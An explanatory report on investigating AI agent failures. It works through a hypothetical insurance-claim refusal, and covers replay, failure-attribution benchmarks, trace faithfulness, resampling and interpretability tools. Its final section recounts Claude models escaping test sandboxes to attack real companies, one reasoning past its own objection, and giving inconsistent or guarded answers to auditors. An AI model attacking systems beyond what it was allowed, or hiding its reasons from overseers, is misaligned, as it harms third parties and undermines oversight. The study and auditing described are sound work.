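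| Corrected time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 02:40:48 | Step 1: agent opens the claim | Insurer's log |
| 02:41:02 | Step 4: agent opens the doctor's letter, which mentions an old, healed back injury | Insurer's log |
| 02:41:10 | Step 5: database lists the injury as still under treatment | Insurer's and database company's logs |
| 02:41:16 | Gap: a model call with no matching entry at the insurer | Developer's log |
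| 02:41:22 | Step 7: agent drafts a refusal for a pre-existing condition | Insurer's log |
| 02:41:29 | Step 8: agent checks its draft against the documents and passes it | Insurer's log |
| 02:41:37 | Step 9: agent sets the claim to "refused" | Insurer's log and claims system |
| 02:41:39 | Overnight update marks the injury as healed | Database company's log |
| 02:41:50 | Step 11: agent emails the claimant | Insurer's log and email server |

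The gap has its own row because it may matter. The insurer's software may have repeated a request after a network fault, or it may have queried the model again after the model first proposed paying the claim. The developer's copy of the call would show which happened, if the developer agrees to share it.

With the timeline in place, the investigator tests each of the insurer's rules. The agent followed the rule to open every attached document before refusing a claim. It broke the rule that a handler must approve medical refusals, because the log shows that it never asked for approval. A third rule might forbid the software from asking the model again after it has proposed to pay. Until somebody explains the missing call, compliance with that rule is undecidable, and the investigator should report that instead of assuming that the software complied.

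### Replaying the decision

The investigator may also want to replay the decision with the same system version and the logged inputs. If the replayed agent refuses the claim in exactly the same words, the log very probably contains the real inputs and the right version. A different answer is much weaker evidence that the log is wrong, because replay can fail even when the log is accurate.

The developer may have retired the model version. The insurer can guard against this by using a model with public weights and keeping a copy, or by having the developer promise to keep old versions available for investigations.

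Outside data may also have changed. If the replayed agent queries the live database, it will find that the injury has healed and may pay the claim. The investigator should give it the recorded tool results instead. This works until the replayed agent makes a query that the original agent did not make, because the log has no answer for it.

Randomness is another cause. The travel agent ran at a temperature of 0.2, so the model chose its words partly at random. Software can repeat those choices if it logs the seed, the number from which a computer generates a random sequence. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable next token, so in theory the same input produces the same text.

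Rerunning a prompt often doesn't reproduce the original answer, even at temperature zero. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

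The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

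Thinking Machines Lab found that the wording of one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change the answer. Engineers often attribute this variation instead to the unpredictable order in which a chip's many processors finish their work.

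The company rewrote the low-level routines for three operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fixed version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, or about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That version also accepts a seed with each request, which allows exact replay at temperatures above zero.

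A developer has to use such a mode when the agent makes its decision. If it switches the mode on only for the investigation, the replays will match each other but may all differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured a similar problem in the software around an agent. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored each state several times, and let a fixed program continue from there. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

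The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved it too, every copy matched the original. The final score was the same in every run, so an investigator who compared only final outcomes would have missed the problem. Investigators should check a replay against the original record step by step, because agreement between replays is weak evidence that they are accurate.

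If exact replay is impossible, an investigator can run the agent 100 times on the logged inputs and count how often it refuses the claim. If it refuses 96 times, refusal was its usual response, whereas if it refuses 4 times, the claimant was unlucky. Either result is useful, but neither confirms what happened in the original run.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A timeline with eleven steps is short enough for a person to read, but many runs have a hundred or more, and the mistake may come long before its effects. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the benchmark Who&When, which contains 184 logs of failed runs by systems of several agents. People labelled each log with the agent at fault and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would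 have made the run succeed:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{the run succeeds if the agent acts correctly at step } t\}.$$

The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set the harder task of finding and classifying every error in a run. Its 148 traces contain 841 errors, nearly six per trace, including invented facts, badly chosen tools and failed connections. Some traces were too long for the models of the time to read at once. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

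Methods for finding the decisive step have improved much since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which earlier steps each step drew information from, then trace how a mistake spread. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent omitted a film when comparing two rankings at step 16, and this led to a wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16. On Who&When, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%, and came within three steps in 71.7%. That is accurate enough to help a human investigator decide where to start reading, but not to settle a dispute.

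Higher scores usually come from artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* created each of its 12,326 failed runs by replaying a successful run up to a chosen point and inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes only cases in which the error turned success into failure, so the decisive step is known. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3% of the time. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because existing methods already solve nearly all of them.

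Natural failures are harder to trace than artificial ones. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by their wording. It found the exact step at fault in 90.9% of the artificial failures but in only 27.1% of the natural ones in another benchmark, TraceElephant. Part of the drop may come from training data, since TraceElephant has about 220 failures and the artificial set has 6,257. Artificial failures also have one clear mistake in a run that would otherwise have succeeded, while a natural failure may have several mistakes and no obvious turning point.

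Fuller logs make it easier to find what caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built the TraceElephant benchmark from complete traces because the Who&When logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. On TraceElephant, the best method that only read the logs found the right step 30.3% of the time with the full trace, and about 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting the method rerun the system and test its guesses raised its accuracy with the full trace to 33.3%. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

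The method was 30.3% accurate when it also had the correct answer to the task, and 26.1% accurate without it. Someone investigating a disputed insurance claim usually has no correct answer to give the method, because the parties disagree about what the decision should have been.

People find the task difficult too. When experts first labelled TraceElephant independently, their agreement was 0.64 on the decisive step and 0.72 on the agent at fault, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

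People sometimes disagree about which step was faulty because they mean different things by the term. In the travel claim, the run first went wrong at step 5, when the database supplied out-of-date information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) would call this the origin of the failure. If only the agent's own actions count, the decisive error under the Who&When definition is step 7, where the agent trusted the database over the doctor's letter. Chen and colleagues would choose step 8, because they blame a checking step if its job was to catch an earlier mistake and the system could still have recovered.

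All three answers are reasonable, so an investigator should state which definition she is using. She may also need to name more than one step, as *SIRCA* (2026) and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allow.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp raise the more basic objection that someone who only reads a transcript cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. The agent might have refused the claim even if the database had been correct, for instance because it treats any back injury as a current condition. To find out, an investigator has to correct the entry and run the agent again from that point.

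### When only the text survives

Sometimes the logs are gone, or someone has copied an agent's text into an email or report without recording its source. If several agents contributed, an investigator may not know which one wrote the disputed sentence. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose marking the text itself, a method they call implicit execution tracing.

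Each agent has a secret key that slightly raises the probability of some words and lowers that of others as the agent writes, in a pattern that changes with the preceding words. Readers don't notice, and the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. An auditor who holds all the keys can later move along the text in short windows and calculate how well each window fits each agent's pattern. Where the best match changes, one agent probably stopped writing and another took over.

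In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had to work from unmarked text, got at most about 32% right.

The researchers then removed all the agents' names from the Who&When logs and asked which agent had caused each failure. Without the names, the answer was right in 0% to 4% of cases when the text was unmarked and 21% to 24% when it was marked. With both the marking and the original names, it was right in 33% to 54% of cases. Knowing which agent wrote a passage therefore helps, but isn't enough to establish which one made the mistake.

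The method has to be in place before the agents write anything, and the agents' operators have to cooperate. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and the researchers did not test whether somebody could forge them. The method also recovers nothing about actions that leave no text. If the insurer lost its log, marks in the refusal email might show which agent wrote the email, but not whether any agent had opened the doctor's letter. The developer's list of calls and the database company's queries would be more useful.

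### From the faulty step to the responsible party

People who agree on which step was faulty may still disagree about who is responsible for it. The agent drafted the refusal at step 7, but an agent cannot pay compensation or change its own instructions, and several organisations influenced that step. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility in such systems as a chain that can run from a user through an agent and its tools to an outside service. When several parts of a system act together, the chain can become a network.

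The kinds of cause that Ezell and colleagues distinguish can also show who could have acted differently. The out-of-date record was part of the agent's circumstances, and the database company could have updated it sooner. The agent made an error in handling information when it trusted the record over a recent letter, and the developer might reduce such errors through training. But if version 14 of the instructions told the agent to prefer the database whenever documents conflicted, the agent was following a bad instruction from the insurer. Either way, the insurer let the agent refuse medical claims without enforcing its own approval rule. The timeline supports all of these findings except the one about the instructions, which the investigator has to check by reading version 14.

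Some failures have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs for this reason before labelling the agents' mistakes. An automated method that always names an agent and a step would have wrongly attributed all 12 failures to an agent.

*CARE* separates the possible causes by replaying a failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. For the travel claim, an investigator could run version 13 of the instructions with the same model and the same recorded data. If the agent then pays, the change to version 14 caused the failure. Knowing that version 14 was new would not be enough to show this, because other things may have changed in the same week. When replay cannot isolate a cause, *CARE* labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown", so that developers do not retrain a model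 to work around a broken tool.

The three companies may argue for months about their shares of the blame. The claimant's contract is with the insurer, which can reconsider her claim as soon as it knows that the injury had healed.

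## Establishing why the system acted as it did

The timeline of the travel claim shows that the agent refused it 27 seconds after reading an out-of-date medical record, but not that the record caused the refusal. The insurer needs to know whether it did before it can fix the fault, and the database company will want to know before accepting any blame.

Investigators have five main ways to look for the cause. They need different access to the model and depend on different assumptions.

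| Method | What the investigator needs | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reasoning trace | The full trace | The model wrote down what influenced it |
| Question the model afterwards | The transcript and the same model version | The model can tell why it acted and reports it honestly |
| Score the inputs, or find the smallest change that reverses the decision | Repeated access to the model | Each input has an effect of its own, and the altered inputs are realistic |
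| Resample with one detail changed | The transcript, the same version and many runs | The edited case differs from the original only in that detail |
| Read the internal activity | The model's weights and special tools | The tools describe the activity accurately |

### Reading the reasoning trace

Suppose the developer hands over the full reasoning trace. Just before drafting the refusal, the model wrote that the database listed the injury as still under treatment, so the claimant must have had the condition when she bought the policy. That reason is plausible, but the refusal may have had another cause that does not appear in the trace.

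Researchers measure this risk by adding a known influence to a model's prompt. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably changed its answer, and a faithful trace should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is faithful. In a further experiment, models trained to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

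Later results vary widely between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models in 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These figures also depend on how researchers define acknowledgement. Three automated classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same 10,276 cases.

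The final answer is a much poorer guide than the trace to why a model acted as it did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, an investigator who read only the answer would have missed the hint's influence. In 11.8% of cases, the model did not acknowledge the hint in either the answer or the trace. The travel claimant has only the refusal email, which corresponds to the answer.

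Planted hints are artificial, so the rates at which models acknowledge them may not carry over to insurance claims. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, warns that existing faithfulness tests are tied to particular tasks and may not generalise. The rates can also vary greatly with the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

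A trace can also contain a respectable reason for doing the wrong task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that departed from a source text when their task was to follow it. In 65.1% of the traces from a Claude Sonnet model, the reasoning called the source misinformation and an unfaithful answer followed. GPT-4o's traces more often discussed the structure of the document and never mentioned departing from it. Someone who read those Claude traces without the original instruction would see only responsible-looking reasoning, so an investigator should read the two together.

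Reading a trace also gives little idea of which parts of it mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took small models' solutions to mathematics problems and restarted the model 50 times from each step. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the share of restarts that reached the original answer. In one solution, the model twice checked for an error. The first check had no effect, but the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a wrong sign. When other language models tried to identify the important steps from the text, the best one scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Extra training helped, though mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

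A step can be logically necessary and still score zero on this measure if the model would nearly always have written something equivalent. Many traces had no important step, especially on easier problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the trace's role to the task's difficulty. A routine refusal is an easy task for a current model, so the reasoning written before it may have had little to do with the outcome.

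The newest models depend on written reasoning even less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Traces are still worth reading, because a reason that appears in a trace is stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the model had written that the claimant's name made it suspicious, that would be strong evidence of discrimination, but the absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that the insurer did not discriminate.

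### Questioning the model afterwards

An investigator can also ask the model directly. Anthropic did this when investigating four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Its researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and recorded the model's reply. For the travel claim, the investigator could cut the transcript off after the refusal at step 9 and ask the model what led to it.

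When an investigator asks a model why it acted as it did, the reply comes from a new run, and the model may work out a plausible reason from the transcript as a stranger would. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that a follow-up question lets a model combine clues it had not put together when it acted. The paper adds that the method relies on the model to answer honestly.

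The wording of a question also affects the answer. Anthropic's researchers found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often drew a different response from a pointed one about whether the model was connected to the real internet. A pointed question can suggest its own answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the follow-up question asked models whether they had noticed any hints, suggested answers or metadata, and whether these had influenced them. A model that had overlooked the hint at first would almost certainly notice it once asked.

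The investigator should ask the model about its decision in several wordings, many times each, and compare how often it gives each answer. She can include a decoy, such as asking whether the claimant's age affected the decision when the model was never given the age. If the model often answers yes, its statements that other factors affected the decision are also weak evidence.

### Scoring the inputs

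Feature-attribution methods are the usual tools for a model that works on a table of numbers, such as the insurer's fraud score. They divide a result among the inputs, so a claim's score of 0.83 might come with a list of how much each fact about the claim contributed. But there are many reasonable ways to divide it.

Suppose a typical claim scores 0.20. A new policy alone leaves the score at 0.20, and so does a large claim, but a large claim on a new policy scores 0.83. One method removes each fact in turn and measures the drop. It gives both facts 0.63, which adds up to 1.26, twice the actual rise. Another method adds each fact to a typical claim and gives both of them zero. A third, based on Shapley values from game theory, averages over the orders in which the facts could be added:

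$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 0.63) = 0.315 \text{ for each fact.}$$

All three calculations are correct. They measure different things, and a chart headed "reasons for this score" will not usually tell a customer which.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six popular attribution methods on four real datasets. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how to rank them, and even whether an input raised or lowered the model's output. Practitioners had no principled way to choose between the methods and mostly chose by habit or convenience. In a dispute, each side could therefore pick the method that favours its case. To prevent this, an auditor should choose a method before seeing the results, or report the results of several.

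Attribution is harder still for text. A method that blanks out the words "back injury" in the doctor's letter might show no change in the system's output because the database record contains the same words. Du and colleagues criticize methods that remove or replace words for this reason, since the remaining text can supply what is missing.

Another approach is to give a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving these to affected people in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The insurer might tell a customer that her claim would have scored below the 0.80 threshold for a fraud investigation if she had claimed £40 less. She can understand this without knowing the formula.

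But it might also be true that she would have avoided investigation by buying the policy six days earlier. Whether £40 is a smaller change than six days depends on how the insurer chooses to compare pounds with days, so the insurer can pick the less embarrassing answer. The smallest change may also be impossible, such as being three years younger. And a fact that raised the score a lot can be missing from the explanation if a small change to another fact is enough to reverse the result.

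### Resampling with one detail changed

Resampling is the most direct way to test what caused an agent's action, and it can also check a reasoning trace. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor listed as decisive in a model's trace and seeing whether the decision changes as the trace implies. In the travel claim, that factor was the database record, so the investigator starts by changing that record.

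She restores the transcript to the moment just after step 5, when the record had arrived, and lets the agent continue 100 times. It refuses the claim in 84 runs. Then she removes the record and runs the agent another 100 times from the same point. This time it refuses in 31. The difference, with its 95% margin of error, is

$$(0.84 - 0.31) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{100} + \frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{100}} = 0.53 \pm 0.12.$$

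The record raised the probability of refusal by an estimated 53 percentage points, and the true figure is probably between 41 and 65. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Since the investigator changed only the record, it was a cause of refusals in this transcript with this version of the agent, whatever reasons the model gave. To reduce the margin of error from 12 points to 5, she would need about 535 runs of each kind.

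The result is less definite about the refusal that the claimant received. If the same 100 runs were made with and without the record, 84 would end in refusal with it and 31 without it. Removing the record must therefore prevent at least 53 of the 84 refusals (63%). It can prevent at most 69 (82%), because only 69 runs without the record avoid refusal. Leaving sampling error aside, the chance that this claimant would not have been refused without the record is between 63% and 82%. More runs would not show where in that range the chance falls, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the record.

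The remaining 31 refusals also need explaining. The doctor's letter mentions the injury too, and may sometimes be enough to cause a refusal by itself. If two documents are each enough to cause a refusal, removing only one may have no visible effect, and a careless investigator who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Removing the record answers a slightly different question from the one the database company cares about, because it takes away the whole medical history along with the wrong entry. Having no history might itself make the agent more or less cautious. A better edit would change only "under treatment" to "healed". If refusals stayed near 84, the agent would be reacting to any record of a back injury, and the database company's delay would have made no difference. If they fell to near zero, the outdated entry was the problem. Even then, the investigator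 would not know why the agent gave the database more weight than a recent letter. She could test that by editing version 14 of the instructions.

The point from which the agent is restarted also matters. If she had restarted it after step 7, the transcript would already have contained the draft refusal, and the agent might have followed it whatever the record contained. Anthropic lists this as a limit of its own resampling, because bad behaviour earlier in a transcript can carry over into the reruns. It also used a language model to make up the results of later tool calls, and these may not resemble real ones.

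An investigator who tries enough edits will find one that seems to matter. If she tests 20 edits that have no effect, each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. She should report every edit she tried and repeat any surprising result with fresh runs.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. They don't need to have been saved, because running the same model version over the logged transcript reproduces them, apart from small rounding differences. But this requires the model's weights, so for the travel claim the developer would have to do this itself or give an investigator unusual access.

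Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to translate activations into ordinary text using two language models. The first turns an activation $h$ into a short description, and the second produces a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ from that description alone. Training reduces the average error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of what the activation represents. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

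In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. A separate technique for estimating how much internal features influence an output supported this account. An investigator of the travel claim would similarly ask why the agent followed one of two conflicting sources.

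The tool can give false descriptions because its training rewards accurate rebuilding without checking whether a description is true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. The researchers could check these claims against the text the model had read, but nobody can check a claim about what the model "suspected" that way. They therefore recommend using translations to form hypotheses and confirming those hypotheses by other methods.

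The tool can also miss things. In a test of whether a model would blackmail an engineer, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool found signs of that suspicion. The researchers had translated only 50 tokens from each response. Each translation takes about 500 tokens of output, so covering more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript is impractical. If the travel agent's transcript has 50,000, the investigator has to choose which parts to translate.

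Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 gives Anthropic's current judgement that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, but that the tools for doing it are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's production monitors already build on such tools. A regulator should give a translated activation about as much weight as an anonymous tip, enough to justify an investigation but not to decide its outcome.

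In its investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic trusted traces and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It was less sure of resampling and the internal tools, which are sensitive to the details of their setup. That ranking is reasonable for long and complicated attacks. For the travel claim, resampling should probably come first, because the outcome is a yes or no, the edit is to a single entry in a record, and the result does not depend on the model's account of itself.

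### Systems that are interpretable from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that companies should use interpretable models for important decisions rather than try to explain black box models afterward. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, she argued, because otherwise it could replace the model. The person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case.

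Rudin also argued that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A list of three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. The insurer could test whether a table of points for the age of the policy, the size of the claim and a few other facts works as well as its current fraud score. If it did, anyone could check a score by hand, and the dispute over attribution methods would end.

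The main reply is that this works for tables with meaningful columns, which Rudin's claim was about, but not for letters. Nobody has a short list of rules that can process a doctor's letter as well as a language model can, so an insurer that insisted on one would have to go back to having people read the letters.

Large networks may be easier to interpret than researchers have assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that the tangled neurons of one much-studied image model came largely from ordinary design problems. With better designs, he reports, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Even so, knowing what individual neurons respond to is far from enough to explain why an agent refused a claim. Meanwhile, two leading research teams have become less ambitious.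 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more practical problems, and Anthropic's team has now made a similar change.

An insurer can get part of the benefit today by dividing the job. A language model reads the documents and fills in a short form with the condition, the date of last treatment and the source of each fact. Rules that people wrote and can read then determine whether the claim is paid. The model can still misread a letter, and the rules can be unfair even if they are clear. But the log of the travel claim would show the entry "under treatment, source: database" and the rule that led to the refusal. An auditor could correct the entry, apply the rule again and see at once whether the claimant should have been paid.

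## A worked case from Anthropic's 2026 transcript reviews

Anthropic used several of these methods on its own models in 2026, after discovering that the models had broken into real companies' computers during tests. The search that found the first incidents took about a day. Anthropic then published an explanation, which it withdrew six weeks later. It was fairly candid in its reports about what went wrong with both the audit and the models.

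### Three incidents in two days

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic decided to check whether Claude had ever done something similar. Anthropic generally stores the transcripts of its benchmark tests, so it could review months of runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on Thursday 23 July. It covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computers. Staff found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all such evaluations. By Friday they had identified three incidents across six runs. On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified the affected organisations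 and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach a third.

In each incident, the model's task was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, searched for another and broke into a real company's application.

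Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, while an alignment failure is a fault in how the model tends to behave. The company argued that the models had received false information about their surroundings and had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack when it realised its target was real. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents could not support a firm comparison, but it thought they fitted a pattern in which more advanced models behave better.

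Much of the evidence against this reading was already in the July report. Opus 4.7 had identified the systems it was in as a real company's and carried on. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it had then reasoned itself out of that objection. Anthropic had read the right transcripts and reported these passages, but it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

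### What the July search missed

In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, when it found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had relied on an AI agent for that search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The missed runs included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine in January, about three months before the earliest incident in the July report.

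Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which studies what models could do in the wrong hands, along with training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A filter selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

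The scan found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked, but four is a small sample. A scan that caught only 47% of serious incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time, since $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$. The known incidents were probably easier to find than unknown ones, because Anthropic had already studied them when it designed the scan. A filter for internet access could also miss a model that did damage inside a closed system.

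### The explanation starts to change

By 31 August 2026, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic was less sure that the fault was mainly operational. It added two faults in the models to its explanation. The models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, which Anthropic called motivated reasoning. They were also willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic said it did not yet know whether the models had realised they were on the real internet and knowingly disregarded the signs.

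Anthropic still thought the tests were partly to blame, because a false statement about internet access may have led Claude to doubt that real systems were real. It now asks testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). This is sensible because an instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, while a claim becomes false and may mislead the model.

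The intrusions had gone unnoticed for months partly because Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. The four incidents involved seven runs, and a check of a random tenth of all runs would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven. Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors runs live. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person.

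### Why Anthropic withdrew its first conclusion

On 9 September Anthropic published its full reanalysis. Its July interpretation had relied on the models' reasoning traces, in which the models regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributed the incidents to recklessness and to what it now called biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions. The misconfiguration had made the intrusions possible, but Anthropic no longer thought the misconfiguration could explain the models' behaviour.

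The most serious findings concern Mythos 5. Researchers took the results of its tool calls and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, so Mythos 5 could recognise such evidence when it saw it in isolation. During the run, however, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them in its trace as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

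The 79% and 1% figures don't measure quite the same thing. Researchers asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, whereas in the original run they counted what the model wrote without being asked. The original model had also read a prompt telling it that it had no internet access. A person whose employer had given the same assurance might discount odd signs too. So the comparison shows that the context changed how the model read the evidence, but not, by itself, that the model was unreasonable.

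The resampling results are harder to explain as an honest mistake. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, adding details that made the internet look more real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often.

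When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This partly supports the July reading, because the model mostly stopped once the target was unmistakably real. But it had continued despite a great deal of doubt, when a careful person would have stopped to check. Anthropic found that the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

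### Answers that changed with the question

Researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 of roughly 1,880, and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It later rose to about 40% after a "compaction", in which software condenses a long transcript to make room for more text. An investigator who questioned the model at only one point could have got very different results depending on which point they chose.

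The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). Anthropic says this effect is not large, but it complicates interviewing a model as part of an audit, since auditors are the kind of reader who seems to make the model less forthcoming.

When the model conceded some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it retreated to claiming that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. Because some of its answers contradicted each other, Anthropic concludes that at least one could not have been an honest report of its beliefs.

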